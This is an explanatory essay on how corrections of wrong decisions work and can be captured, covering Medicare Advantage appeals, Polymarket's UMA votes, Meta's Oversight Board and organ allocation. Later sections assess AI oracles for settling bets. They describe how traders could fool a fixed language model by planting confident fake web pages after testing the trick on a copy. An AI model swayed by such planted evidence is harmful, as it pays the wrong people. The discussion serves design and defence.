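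Delay and cost also discourage appeals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, and many members pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital. A patient might reasonably accept a worse option that is available right away. The risk of going into debt if they lost may also have deterred people in Arkansas who had no savings.

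There is little direct evidence on whether disadvantaged people in Medicare Advantage appeal less. Insurers report totals for each contract, so the data can't be broken down by members' income or health. People already living in nursing homes seem particularly exposed, since insurers denied 40% of their requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11% of everyone else's. Many of them would probably need help to appeal.

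In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, people or their providers appealed 19.6% of denials for regular ambulance trips in 2022 and won 26.3% of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and supplies, but won 63.9% of them. The difference may depend on who has help appealing. An ambulance company that carries the same patient every week has a lot of money at stake and can pay someone to file appeals. A patient who needs a special mattress is less likely to have that help, so perhaps only the clearest cases are appealed.

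If people with dementia rarely appeal, an algorithmic fault that mainly affects them will produce few reversals. An agency that uses appeals to find faults may then fix less serious ones first, because the people those faults affect are better able to appeal.

### How wrong denials can pay

The Medicare Rights Center explains that the government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed amount for each member, regardless of how much care the member uses. An insurer can therefore make money from wrong denials even if it reverses every denial that someone appeals.

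An average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $16,000 in 2023. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 such stays and pays for $4,000 of home care instead, saving $12,000 each time. At the real appeal rate for these denials, 18 patients would appeal. Even if all of them won, the insurer would save $984,000 on the other 82. Handling the appeals at $500 each would cost $9,000. A regulator would have to fine the insurer about $54,000 per reversal to cancel the gain.

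Some of the savings may disappear if patients recover badly and need more hospital care later. The incentive also doesn't prove that any insurer refuses care on purpose. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that for-profit plans denied long-term hospital and rehabilitation care more often than nonprofit ones. This is consistent with the incentive affecting denials, though the plans' patients may differ. But an insurer that saves money by denying care has little financial reason to look for mistakes that nobody has complained about. A government can benefit in the same way, as Australia's did from Robodebt.

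### What can high and low overturn rates mean?

A very high overturn rate may mean that an insurer gives in whenever anyone objects. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials for skilled nursing admission. Either almost all of those denials were wrong, or it was approving nearly everything that people contested. KFF suggests that Medicare Advantage insurers may give in to avoid independent review, which is automatic when they uphold their own denials and can lower a plan's quality rating if they lose.

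Insurers have a more innocent explanation. Their trade body, AHIP, says that doctors often supply missing paperwork on appeal and that the Inspector General ignored this. It is probably true of many cases. But in the 2019 sample, some insurers had asked for documents that were already in the file, and missing paperwork doesn't obviously explain why reversals were so much rarer for other kinds of care:

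| Type of care, June 2024 | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Requests still refused afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 57% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 47% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 10% |

The last column combines the other three. The 95% figure attracted the most attention, but patients were far more likely to end up without care if they asked for a long-term hospital. Those denials may have been more accurate, or insurers may have fought harder because a stay costs about $43,000. Either could explain a low overturn rate, and so could reviewers who defer to the first decision, like the hearing officers in Idaho.

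Making appeals easier can lower the overturn rate while correcting more mistakes. Suppose the insurer in the worked example introduces a one-click appeal, which 80% of people wrongly denied and 40% of those rightly denied use. Reviewers of the same quality would reverse 1,080 of 4,400 denials, so the overturn rate would fall from 39% to 25%, while the number of wrong denials left standing would fall from 775 to 280. An agency should welcome this change because more wrong denials are corrected, but the lower overturn rate doesn't show that the insurer's initial decisions have improved.

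### Which figures belong together?

Readers need the numbers of denials and appeals to interpret an overturn rate, including the 59% that Appeals Centre Europe reports for social media disputes. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the Medicare Advantage overturn rate at 67% for 2025. But insurers only had to publish percentages, so KFF averaged the largest insurers' rates, weighted by membership. Without the underlying counts, we can't tell how much of the apparent fall from 81% is real.

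Denial rates can mislead in the same way. In 2024 UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests, while Elevance, another insurer, denied 4.2%. But Elevance handled three requests per member and UnitedHealth handled one, so each denied about 13 requests for every 100 members.

An agency or platform that wanted people to judge its decisions fairly would publish these pairs:

- the overturn rate and the share of adverse decisions that people appealed
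- the number of reversals based on new evidence and the number based on the original file
- the share of wrong decisions in random samples of contested and uncontested cases
- the share of refusals that were wrong and the share of approvals that were wrong

Yaver has proposed a rule that insurers explain each reversal, which is close to the second pair. The rule would help settle the argument about missing paperwork.

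A rule proposed in 2026 would make US insurers publish counts as well as percentages, including how many requests they still refuse after an appeal. It would not require separate figures for each type of care, so an insurer could still combine a 95% overturn rate for nursing facilities with a 36% rate for long-term hospitals. Medicare Advantage plans may have to report figures by type of care from 2027, but KFF expects the data to take several years to become available. A bill in Congress would also require these plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI.

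## How can the power to override be captured?

A power to correct wrong results can also change right ones, so people with something to gain may try to control it. A reviewer may have a financial stake in the result or depend on one of the parties for funding. A party may control the evidence the reviewer sees. Someone may also privately approach a person who can intervene, without the others affected ever finding out. Each of these has happened, though it is often hard to prove that the influence changed a result.

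### How Polymarket pays out

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people bet on questions such as whether two countries will sign a treaty by June. They buy Yes or No shares. Each share on the winning side pays $1, and the others pay nothing. On Polymarket's main international platform, the smart contract that holds the money relies on an oracle from UMA, a separate cryptocurrency project.

Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, a deposit they lose if the answer is wrong. Other people then have between two hours and two days to challenge it, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). If nobody does, the contract accepts the answer. A challenger must post a bond too. Nechepurenko explains in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) that a first challenge usually resets the question, so someone has to propose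 an answer again. A challenge to the new proposal can send the question to a vote.

The voters are anonymous holders of UMA's cryptocurrency and get one vote per token. Voting takes two to four days. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their staked tokens to the winning side.

Few questions get that far. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 challenges to 159,447 proposals up to the end of November 2025, or about 1%, and only 253 were second-round challenges. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* puts the share of challenged proposals slightly higher, at about 1.5%. Many challenges are routine. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that more than half of the challenges they studied were against proposals made too early.

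Polymarket says that only 0.21% of its markets went to a vote in the year to May 2026. But the number of votes is growing with the platform. Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, counted 354 in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. A low dispute rate is also weak evidence that the votes are safe, because someone who wants to steal a payout needs to win only one large dispute.

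### When the voters have placed bets

In March 2025, Polymarket users were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The market had about $7 million in trading volume. Someone proposed Yes as the outcome although the two countries had not reached a deal, and someone else challenged the proposal. The token holders voted for Yes, and the contract paid the people who had bet on it. The countries did not sign a deal until 30 April.

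Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* blames a single holder with more than 25% of UMA's tokens, but doesn't say whether this holder had bet on Yes. Gensyn is developing a competing oracle, so it has a reason to stress UMA's failures. A quarter of the votes isn't a majority, but other voters may follow a large holder even when they think the holder is wrong, because voters in the minority lose tokens. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, gives the fear of losing tokens as one reason such votes can fail. It found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA votes and 13 controlled more than 65%.

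A voter could profit from a false result even if it lowered the value of her own tokens. Suppose the true answer is No, Yes shares cost 3 cents, and a voter who owns $5 million of UMA tokens buys two million Yes shares for $60,000. If the vote comes out Yes, her shares pay $2 million. The scandal might cut the price of UMA tokens by 20%, which would cost her $1 million, but she would still be $940,000 ahead. The price would have to fall by about 39% to wipe out her profit. In practice, buying that many shares could push up their price, and she would need other voters to join her. At the token's May 2026 price, her $5 million would be about 11% of the supply.

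Polymarket argues that voters have a strong reason to be honest because UMA penalises incorrect votes. The penalty deters a small holder who tries to cheat alone, but not a group that wins, because UMA treats the majority's answer as correct. If the voter in the example succeeds, the people who voted honestly pay the penalty and she receives part of it. Liu and colleagues make a similar criticism of systems in which the vote is final. The main remaining deterrent is a fall in the token's price, which is unrelated to how much someone could gain from a particular market and doesn't compensate the traders who lost.

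The Wall Street Journal investigated these conflicts of interest in May 2026. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, summarises its findings:

- at least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts
- in about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result
- in most disputes, the ten largest wallets had more than half of the voting power

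Devor, writing for Barron's the same month, found conflicts much more often. In a random sample of 50 markets that had gone to a vote, 36 (72%) had at least one voter with an active bet. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 72% and 20%. The two newspapers may have linked wallets to accounts differently or counted different kinds of dispute.

In all 36 markets, the voters with bets voted for the answer that would pay them. This is suspicious but doesn't prove that they voted dishonestly, since someone who believes the answer is Yes might both buy Yes shares and vote Yes. A more informative test would be to remove the votes of everyone with a bet and see whether the result changes. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the votes in question were "meaningless to the final resolution". If so, they didn't decide those markets directly, though they could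 still have influenced other voters.

Some voters defend the conflicts. One is known as Scout, a prominent member of UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, until it removed him over allegations of market manipulation. He admitted that he regularly voted on markets he had bet on, and told the Journal that the alternative to "traders with a conflict of interest" was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point, because working out whether a politician's remark meets a contract's detailed terms takes time, and people with money at stake are the most likely to do it.

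But a trader can share what he knows without voting. Courts let interested people give evidence and have someone else decide. Disinterested voters would need to be paid for their time, but that may not be very expensive. In simulations based on past Polymarket disputes, Liu and colleagues estimated that rewards of about $120 or less would attract enough voters for 99% of the markets their proposed system accepted. Even with high checking costs, the figure stayed below $500. Their system doesn't exclude voters with bets, so these estimates are only a rough guide to what neutral reviewers would cost.

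### Guessing what the majority will say

In the summer of 2025, the outcome of a much larger market depended on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit. He had attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others said it wasn't because the pieces didn't match and he had no tie. People challenged both Yes and No proposals, and the token holders settled on No. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) puts the market's trading volume at more than $200 million. Angry traders alleged manipulation, which Lambur denied.

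This is weaker evidence of capture than the Ukraine deal, because an honest voter could have chosen either answer. Wen and colleagues also tested whether AI models would decide 259 past disputes as UMA had, using only information from before each vote. The best model agreed with UMA in 89.58% of them. That suggests most of UMA's rulings are at least plausible, but it doesn't measure their accuracy, since the voters and the model could make the same mistake. A few of the 27 rulings the model disagreed with could also involve a lot of money.

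Unclear questions make capture easier because voters have to guess what others will say. UMA pays them for agreeing with the majority, and telling the truth is the easiest way to do that only when the answer is obvious. When it isn't, a shared prejudice or a confident announcement can bring voters to agreement as easily as the truth can. Hochgürtel argues in *Guessing Is Not Judging* that guessing how others will vote is different from judging, and that UMA's decisions therefore shouldn't count as arbitration awards.

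A market on whether Donald Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026 shows how quickly this can happen. Trump told reporters that the two had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. Devor reports that a voter with roughly 10% of the vote then announced a Yes vote on the chat platform Discord. The price of Yes rose to 96.5 cents, though there was no fresh news about a conversation. Polymarket then said there was no consensus of credible reporting that they had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market settled on No. Neither the large voter nor Polymarket could decide the question alone, but each could change how others expected the majority to vote.

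### Who pays the reviewer?

A reviewer with no bet on the result may still depend on someone who cares about it. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule Meta on individual posts, but nearly all of its money comes from Meta. To protect the Board, Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, Meta committed $130 million when the Board launched and another $150 million in 2022. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years.

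The trust protects only what Meta has already paid. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told Board members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut the Board's funding significantly that year and had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff were expecting layoffs. Platformer's sources also said Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board, which can review an account ban only if Meta refers it.

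On 28 May, the Board's co-chair announced new funding that he said would go into the trust and secure the Board's work through 2028 (Carozza, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). Rooprai and Singh, reporting for Reuters, put the amount at $13 million. At the rate Meta promised in 2024, that would cover about five months, although it adds to whatever the trust already held.

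Meta may also have a say in whether the Board can find other customers. The Board wants to work with AI companies, which would make it less dependent on Meta. But *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) cites Engadget's report that this would require changes to the Board's legal documents, which Meta has not moved forward with.

There is no good evidence that the Board has softened its rulings to protect its budget. In April 2025 it publicly criticised Meta for "hastily" changing its approach to fact-checking and hateful content. The later cuts could be a punishment for this, but Meta was also cutting costs to pay for AI infrastructure, and Platformer attributes the cuts to budget pressure and changing priorities. Still, even without a threat from Meta, a Board member who wants the institution to survive past 2028 knows that Meta will decide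 whether it does, and might choose milder wording or an easier case.

### Dispute settlement bodies and the users who choose them

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms pay most of the cost of out-of-court dispute settlement but don't choose who provides it. A platform that loses pays the settlement body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user doesn't have to reimburse it unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. The fees a settlement body charges platforms must be reasonable and can't exceed the body's costs. When Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, launched in 2024, it planned to charge platforms €95 a case and users €5.

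This makes it hard for a platform to reward a friendly settlement body with more work. But users choose the body, so one that usually sides with them may attract more cases. Suppose two bodies each charge platforms €95 a case. One sides with users 60% of the time and the other 30%. If users notice and bring 9,000 cases to the first and 1,000 to the second, the first will earn €855,000 and the second €95,000. Limiting fees to costs should prevent large profits, but even a nonprofit needs enough cases to pay its staff.

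Appeals Centre Europe's results don't suggest a simple bias towards users. When the centre had seen the content, it sided with users much more often if they wanted someone else's post removed than if they wanted their own account back. Its thousands of default decisions favoured users, but platforms could have avoided those by sending the content. A smaller bias is still possible, since nobody has independently checked a sample of the decisions.

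The law also limits what a biased settlement body could gain. Its members' pay can't depend on who wins, and the regulator can withdraw its certification. A body that favours users could cost platforms money and damage its own reputation, but it couldn't force platforms to restore anything, because its decisions aren't binding. If the EU made them binding, it would need to worry much more about letting one side choose the reviewer.

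The centre is also linked to Meta, though less directly. It started with a €15 million grant from the Oversight Board's trust, money that had come from Meta. A single grant gives Meta much less influence than yearly funding would, because Meta can't threaten to withhold the next payment.

### Control of the evidence

Someone who controls the evidence a reviewer sees may not need to influence the reviewer. In April 2026, a Polymarket bet on the temperature in Paris depended on one airport sensor. Gensyn reports that the sensor's readings contradicted every other weather source in the city, and one trader won more than $21,000. The authorities were investigating whether someone had tampered with the sensor, perhaps with a hairdryer.

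If someone did, honest voters would have been little help. The contract named the sensor, so a voter who followed the rules would have had to accept its reading. A contract that used the median of three sensors would be safer, because a cheat would have to alter at least two of them. It would also be less likely to pay the wrong people when a sensor broke.

Withholding evidence can be as effective as faking it, as when platforms don't send Appeals Centre Europe the disputed content. The Australian government similarly kept its tribunal losses private, which helped it continue Robodebt.

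### Organs offered out of order

Private access is harder to detect because the people who lose may not know that anyone made a choice. The journalist whose contacts got Meta to reconsider a threatening account needed such access to get the right result. In the American organ transplant system, informal relationships have affected decisions on a much larger scale.

More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ. When a donor dies, a computer ranks the compatible patients by factors such as how ill they are, how long they have waited and how far away they live. A nonprofit called an organ procurement organisation then offers the organ to the patients' hospitals in that order, but it can depart from the list if the organ would otherwise go to waste.

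This exception used to be rare. In February 2025, The New York Times reported that procurement organisations had skipped patients in nearly 20% of transplants from deceased donors the year before, about six times as often as a few years earlier. Over five years, more than 1,200 people had died after getting near the top of a list and being skipped. Some might have died anyway, or their doctors might have refused the organ.

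The procurement organisations say they skip patients to save organs. Suppose a kidney from an older donor has a minor defect, and each hospital takes 30 minutes to refuse it. After 20 refusals, the kidney has deteriorated for ten hours, so it makes sense to call a hospital that often accepts such kidneys. Federal rules adopted in 2020 strengthened the incentive to do this by judging the organisations partly on how many organs are transplanted, and those with the worst results could lose their territory.

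But the Times found that organisations also skipped patients when the organs were healthy. The share of donated kidneys that nobody used rose over the same period, so skipping doesn't seem to have solved the waste problem. It might still have reduced waste, because organisations were also collecting more kidneys from older and sicker donors, which are harder to place.

Some hospitals clearly gained, because procurement organisations sometimes gave a favoured hospital an open offer, which let it choose any of its own patients. The hospital got another transplant, and the organisation saved hours of phone calls. According to the Times, the patients who benefited were disproportionately white or Asian and more likely to have a college degree. Such patients may have been more likely to use the favoured hospitals, so this doesn't prove that anyone chose them for their race or education.

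In August 2024, the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees transplants, told the national transplant network to produce a plan to address the skipping. The health department announced a wider overhaul in July 2025, but this mainly followed an investigation into the treatment of potential donors in and around Kentucky.

This kind of capture doesn't require a bribe. A coordinator who has a kidney to place at 3 a.m. will naturally call the surgeon who usually says yes. If she gives it to the 300th patient on the list, the 299 patients ahead miss a chance at it, and they can't appeal because nobody tells them. A Polymarket trader who loses a disputed vote, by contrast, can see the vote on a public blockchain and complain to thousands of other traders.

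### Does removing people solve the problem?

One response is to give nobody the power to override. Hyperliquid, a competitor of Polymarket, has no token vote. Instead, the computers that run its blockchain use automated newsfeed software to settle each bet against a source named in advance, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). Gensyn proposes using a language model for the first answer and requiring a larger majority to overturn it. The developers would fix the model and its prompt before betting opens, so its answer couldn't depend on who had bet what.

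A fixed model would be an improvement in one respect, because nobody can bribe it after placing a bet or threaten to cut its budget. But someone still has to choose the model, write the prompt, select the sources and word the question. In the suit market, a prompt that counted any matching jacket and trousers as a suit might have produced a different answer from one that relied on how newspapers described the outfit. Whoever wrote the prompt could have decided a market with more than $200 million in trading volume before most people knew there would be a dispute.

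A bet on a company called Strategy shows how much the wording can matter even when people vote. Traders had bet on whether it would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. On 1 June, the day after the deadline, Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. Polymarket told voters that confirmation from outside the period "does not qualify". According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), 98.6% of the voting power then supported No. According to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026), two traders who had bet on Yes sued Polymarket in July.

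The token holders might have voted No without Polymarket's statement, and a reasonable argument supports that reading of the rules. The Defiant says that Polymarket can't override a vote, but that understates the company's influence if voters look to it for the expected answer. Statements like Polymarket's are fairly common. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by question creators, mostly issued after the question had gone to the oracle but before anyone had proposed an answer. Many of them probably fixed honest ambiguities. A machine that followed the latest clarification would give the person writing it even more power, because no voter could object.

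A fixed model also makes the same mistakes every time, which helps anyone who can study it in advance. Gensyn acknowledges that language models tend to favor whichever account sounds more confident. Suppose a trader has a copy of the model and finds that three confident web pages are enough to change its answer on an obscure question. He could buy cheap shares in the wrong answer and then publish the pages. He could test the trick repeatedly on his copy before risking any money, whereas with human voters he would have to guess whether it would work.

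Public agencies face a similar problem. When thousands of Australian assessors used their own judgement about home care, a minister who wanted to save money would have had to influence many of them. With the Integrated Assessment Tool, the government could lower everyone's funding by changing one weight in a formula. That change should be easier to audit than thousands of decisions, because an auditor can run the old and new formulas on the same people and compare the results. But outsiders can do this only if they have both versions. The department published information about the tool's algorithm 11 months after its results became binding.

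## How large a majority should it take to overturn an AI determination?

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, proposes that voters no longer decide individual payouts in prediction markets. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, he suggests that whoever creates a market choose an exact version of a language model, write its prompt, and record both on the blockchain before anyone bets. After the event, the model would run with that prompt, and its answer would decide who receives the money.

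For future markets, people would still decide which models to trust, when to change the defaults and how to handle obviously wrong answers. Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes, but thinks traders can allow for them in the prices they pay. He doesn't say whether someone who lost money to an obviously wrong answer would get it back.

A predictable rule can still pay the wrong people. Hall describes a market on when a US government shutdown would end, whose outcome depended on what a government website showed. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't change until the next day, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost.

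Gensyn's proposal, by contrast, keeps a way to correct the AI, because a large enough majority of token holders could overturn its answer.

### The best threshold on paper

Let ε be the AI's error rate and α the share of votes needed to overturn its answer. Gensyn assumes that one attacker wants a wrong result and that everyone else votes for the truth. The number of votes the attacker needs depends on whether the AI was right:

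- If the AI is right, which has probability 1 − ε, the attacker must overturn its answer and needs a share α of the votes.
- If the AI is wrong, which has probability ε, the attacker only has to stop the others from correcting it, which takes just over 1 − α.

To measure how easy each attack is, Gensyn subtracts the share of votes it needs from 1. An attack that needs 95% of the votes therefore scores 5%, and one that needs 5% scores 95%. Gensyn then multiplies each score by the probability that the AI is right or wrong, as the attack requires. The larger of the two results is the system's vulnerability:

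max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}

A higher threshold lowers the first term and raises the second, so the vulnerability is lowest where the two terms are equal. The first term multiplies out to 1 − ε − α + εα. Setting this equal to εα gives α = 1 − ε, and the vulnerability at that threshold is ε(1 − ε).

| AI's error rate | Best threshold | Vulnerability at best threshold | Vulnerability with a simple majority |
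|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 4.75% | 47.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 45% |

These percentages are not the chance that someone will steal a payout, because the formula doesn't include how many votes an attacker is likely to have. That makes a big difference. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, and Gensyn's other assumptions, an attacker could do the following:

| Attacker's share of votes | Simple majority | 95% threshold |
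|---|---|---|
| 3% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 25% | Nothing | Keep the AI's mistakes |
| 60% | Get any result | Keep the AI's mistakes |
| 96% | Get any result | Get any result |

If no attacker could control half the votes, a simple majority would be better, because the honest voters could correct every mistake. A higher threshold is safer if an attacker might control more than half, or persuade enough other people to follow. In the Ukraine minerals market, the holder whom Gensyn blames had about a quarter of the tokens, but the false answer still won. An AI would probably have answered No, since the two countries had not reached a deal. The holder's side would then have needed 95% of the votes to change that answer.

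### When someone can influence the first answer

A high threshold is safe only if people with money at stake can't influence the AI's answer. If an attacker can make the first answer wrong, a 95% threshold lets him keep it with just over 5% of the votes. Lowering the threshold makes it easier to overturn a false first answer, but also a true one.

If a system has to guard against both attacks, its vulnerability is the larger of α and 1 − α, which reaches its minimum of 50% only with a simple majority. Gensyn therefore concludes that a simple majority is best for a system like UMA's, where anyone can propose the first answer, including someone who has bet on it.

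Fixing the model in advance stops people from changing it after they bet, but they can still try to change what it reads. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) describes how some bettors pressed him to change his report that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles didn't count, so these bettors wanted him to say that Israel had intercepted the missile. Someone forged an email in which he appeared to agree, and another person threatened his life. Fabian refused to change the story and went to the police. If he had given in, a fixed model that relied on his newspaper could have paid the wrong side.

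Planted evidence doesn't always work. *SoK* describes a $44 million market on whom an HBO documentary would name as the inventor of bitcoin. People circulated a fake email from an HBO executive and fake closing credits, but prices hardly moved. Traders could lose money by believing a fake, so they had a strong reason to check. A language model might be easier to fool. Hall recommends prompts that draw on several different sources, which would force an attacker to fake more of them. But if the fakes did change the AI's answer, a high threshold for overturning that answer would help the attacker.

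The person who writes the prompt may also have a stake. Gensyn runs Delphi, where AI settles markets. According to *Building Delphi*, each market's creator picks the model, writes the prompt and keeps a position. Traders can protect themselves if they read the prompt and notice that it favours one side. Gensyn's description of Delphi doesn't include a vote to overturn the model, so in this respect the product is closer to Hall's proposal than to Gensyn's own proposal.

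Both proposals come from people with commercial ties to the industry. Hall works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm, and advises technology companies and blockchain protocols. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026) reports that a16z's crypto fund has led investments in Gensyn, which takes 0.5% of the money traded on Delphi. These ties are a reason to look carefully at the proposals' assumptions, though they don't affect the algebra.

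### How a small minority can block a correction

If overturning an AI determination took 95% of the vote, one large holder could often block the correction of a mistake. Gensyn cites a Wall Street Journal finding that nine wallets control nearly half of UMA's voting power. If "nearly half" means at least 46%, those wallets average more than 5% each, so the largest could probably block a correction alone. Its owner could not reverse the AI's correct answers, but could bet on questions they expected the AI to get wrong.

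A minority can already block a decision. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution* describes a vote in which 65.2% supported Yes and 34.8% said it was too early to decide. Fewer than 6% of voters cast that 34.8%, but they included some of the largest token holders. Neither answer reached the level UMA required, so the question went to another vote. If the first answer had been something other than Yes and overturning it had required 95%, a sixth of that opposition would have been enough to keep it in place.

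Gensyn compares its proposal with a 50% threshold, but UMA raised its threshold to 65% in 2025. When a vote fails, the AI's answer stands under Gensyn's proposal, while UMA votes again and can eventually delete a question that never reaches 65%. UMA's proposal for the change, *Increase SPAT to 65%*, estimated that the higher threshold would have affected only six of 291 votes that year.

UMA counts its 65% as a share of all staked tokens, including those whose owners don't vote. Turnout in 2025 averaged 92% and once fell to 67%. If UMA required 95% on the same basis, a vote with average turnout would fail even if every voter agreed. Gensyn's formula avoids this problem by counting only the votes cast, but low turnout then makes it easier to block a correction. If the owners of half the tokens didn't vote, someone with just over 2.5% of all tokens could block one.

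Gensyn's assumption that the other voters are honest is also doubtful, because many UMA voters have placed bets. UMA's fines are a weak deterrent. When the current voting system launched in 2023, each wrong vote cost about 0.1% of the voter's stake, according to UMA's *DVM 2.0*. A voter with $5 million of tokens staked would have lost about $5,000, far less than a large bet could pay.

### An error rate that varies by question

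Even with honest voters, a designer can't set the threshold at 1 − ε without knowing ε. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a 2026 Yale thesis, three language models received the same evidence on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. Their combined answers were right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies, which suggests that a single average value of ε isn't good enough.

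A designer who believes the AI is wrong 5% of the time might set a 95% threshold for every question. On questions about companies, the actual error rate is 42%, so the vulnerability is 0.42 × 0.95, or about 40%. A simple majority would reduce it to 29%. Overestimating the AI's accuracy can therefore make a high threshold worse than the rule it replaced.

The thesis used small or older models, and current ones should do better. But some of the mistakes came from missing evidence. The actor Glen Powell hosted an episode in season 51 of the comedy show *Saturday Night Live*, but all three models answered that he had not, because none of the ten articles they received mentioned him. A better model with the same articles might only have been able to answer that the evidence was insufficient.

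Like appealed decisions, disputed answers should be wrong much more often than the average answer. Suppose an AI gets 500 of 10,000 questions wrong, and people dispute 400 of the wrong answers and 95 of the right ones. About 81% of the votes will be about a wrong answer. Gensyn's formula gives a lot of weight to the 9,500 right answers, since an attacker could dispute any of them. That makes sense if attacks are common, but if they are rare, the high threshold will mostly hinder honest corrections.

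### Using the AI's confidence

A designer could instead set a different threshold for each answer. Gensyn suggests having the AI estimate its own chance of error and setting the threshold at 1 minus that estimate. Overturning an answer with a 2% chance of error would take 98% of the votes, and overturning one with a 25% chance would take 75%. This works only if the estimates are calibrated and people with bets can't influence them.

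The Yale thesis tested a similar idea, using both the models' confidence and whether they agreed with each other:

| Models' answers | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed, high average confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| All agreed, lower average confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.82% |

The thesis proposes letting the AI settle only the first group and sending the rest to people. This is safer than giving every AI answer a high threshold, because a doubtful answer never becomes the default. But people would have to decide 53% of the questions, whereas they currently dispute only about 1–2% of the answers on Polymarket. The high-confidence cutoff also came from the same questions used to measure accuracy, so the results might be worse on new ones.

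Models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is less reassuring than it seems. A majority vote of the three models should have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent. It was right 83% of the time, barely better than the best single model. Letting the models debate lowered their accuracy to 76%.

Twelve answers in the first group were still wrong. Those would be among the hardest to correct under Gensyn's rule, because the AI would be most confident about them.

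### Does matching UMA's rulings mean being right?

Wen and colleagues ran five language models three times each on their 259 disputed Polymarket questions. The best model matched UMA's final ruling on 232 of them (89.58%), and the worst matched it on 71%.

Wen and colleagues treated UMA's rulings as the truth, so the best model's score of 89.58% measures how often it agreed with UMA. It doesn't establish an error rate of about 10%, which a designer might use to justify a 90% threshold. If UMA's rulings were right 90% of the time, a model that agreed with 89.58% of them could be right anywhere from about 80% to almost 100% of the time on yes-or-no questions. A model that repeated UMA's mistakes would also score higher than one that corrected them.

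UMA's voters also have a reason to repeat each other's mistakes, because they earn money by voting with the majority. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) connects this design to the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

Many of the 259 questions may have been easy. UMA says that more than 80% of disputes are about someone proposing an answer too early, such as naming the winner before a match is over. If 80% of the questions were like this and the best model matched all of them, it matched only about 25 of the other 52, no better than a coin toss. If half were like this, it matched about 79% of the rest. Wen and colleagues didn't report separate results for early proposals and other disputes.

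Some of the rulings may not have come from voters. Under Polymarket's current rules, token holders vote only if someone disputes a second proposal. But Wen and colleagues included markets with at least one dispute, and the typical sequence they describe has only one dispute.

A better test would compare the models and UMA with a panel of experts who had no bets and couldn't see either answer. That still wouldn't settle every question. Gensyn admits that its formula assumes there is a true answer, which is doubtful for the market on Zelensky's suit. Hall gives the example of a market on Venezuela's presidential election, where the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The answer depended on whether the market should follow official information or credible news reports.

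Clearer rules could prevent some of these disputes. In Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, Hall and his colleagues had a language model score the wording of 10,000 contracts for ten kinds of flaw, then trained another model to predict disputes from the scores. Given one disputed contract and one undisputed one, it picked the disputed one about three times in four. Wen and colleagues had found wording to be little help, with their best model predicting disputes with 57% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Hall's team trained its model on past disputes and separated the premature ones from those about substance, which may explain the better result. Their result is good evidence for having people improve the rules in advance, even if they also keep the power to correct individual answers.

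### Can anyone check the AI's answer?

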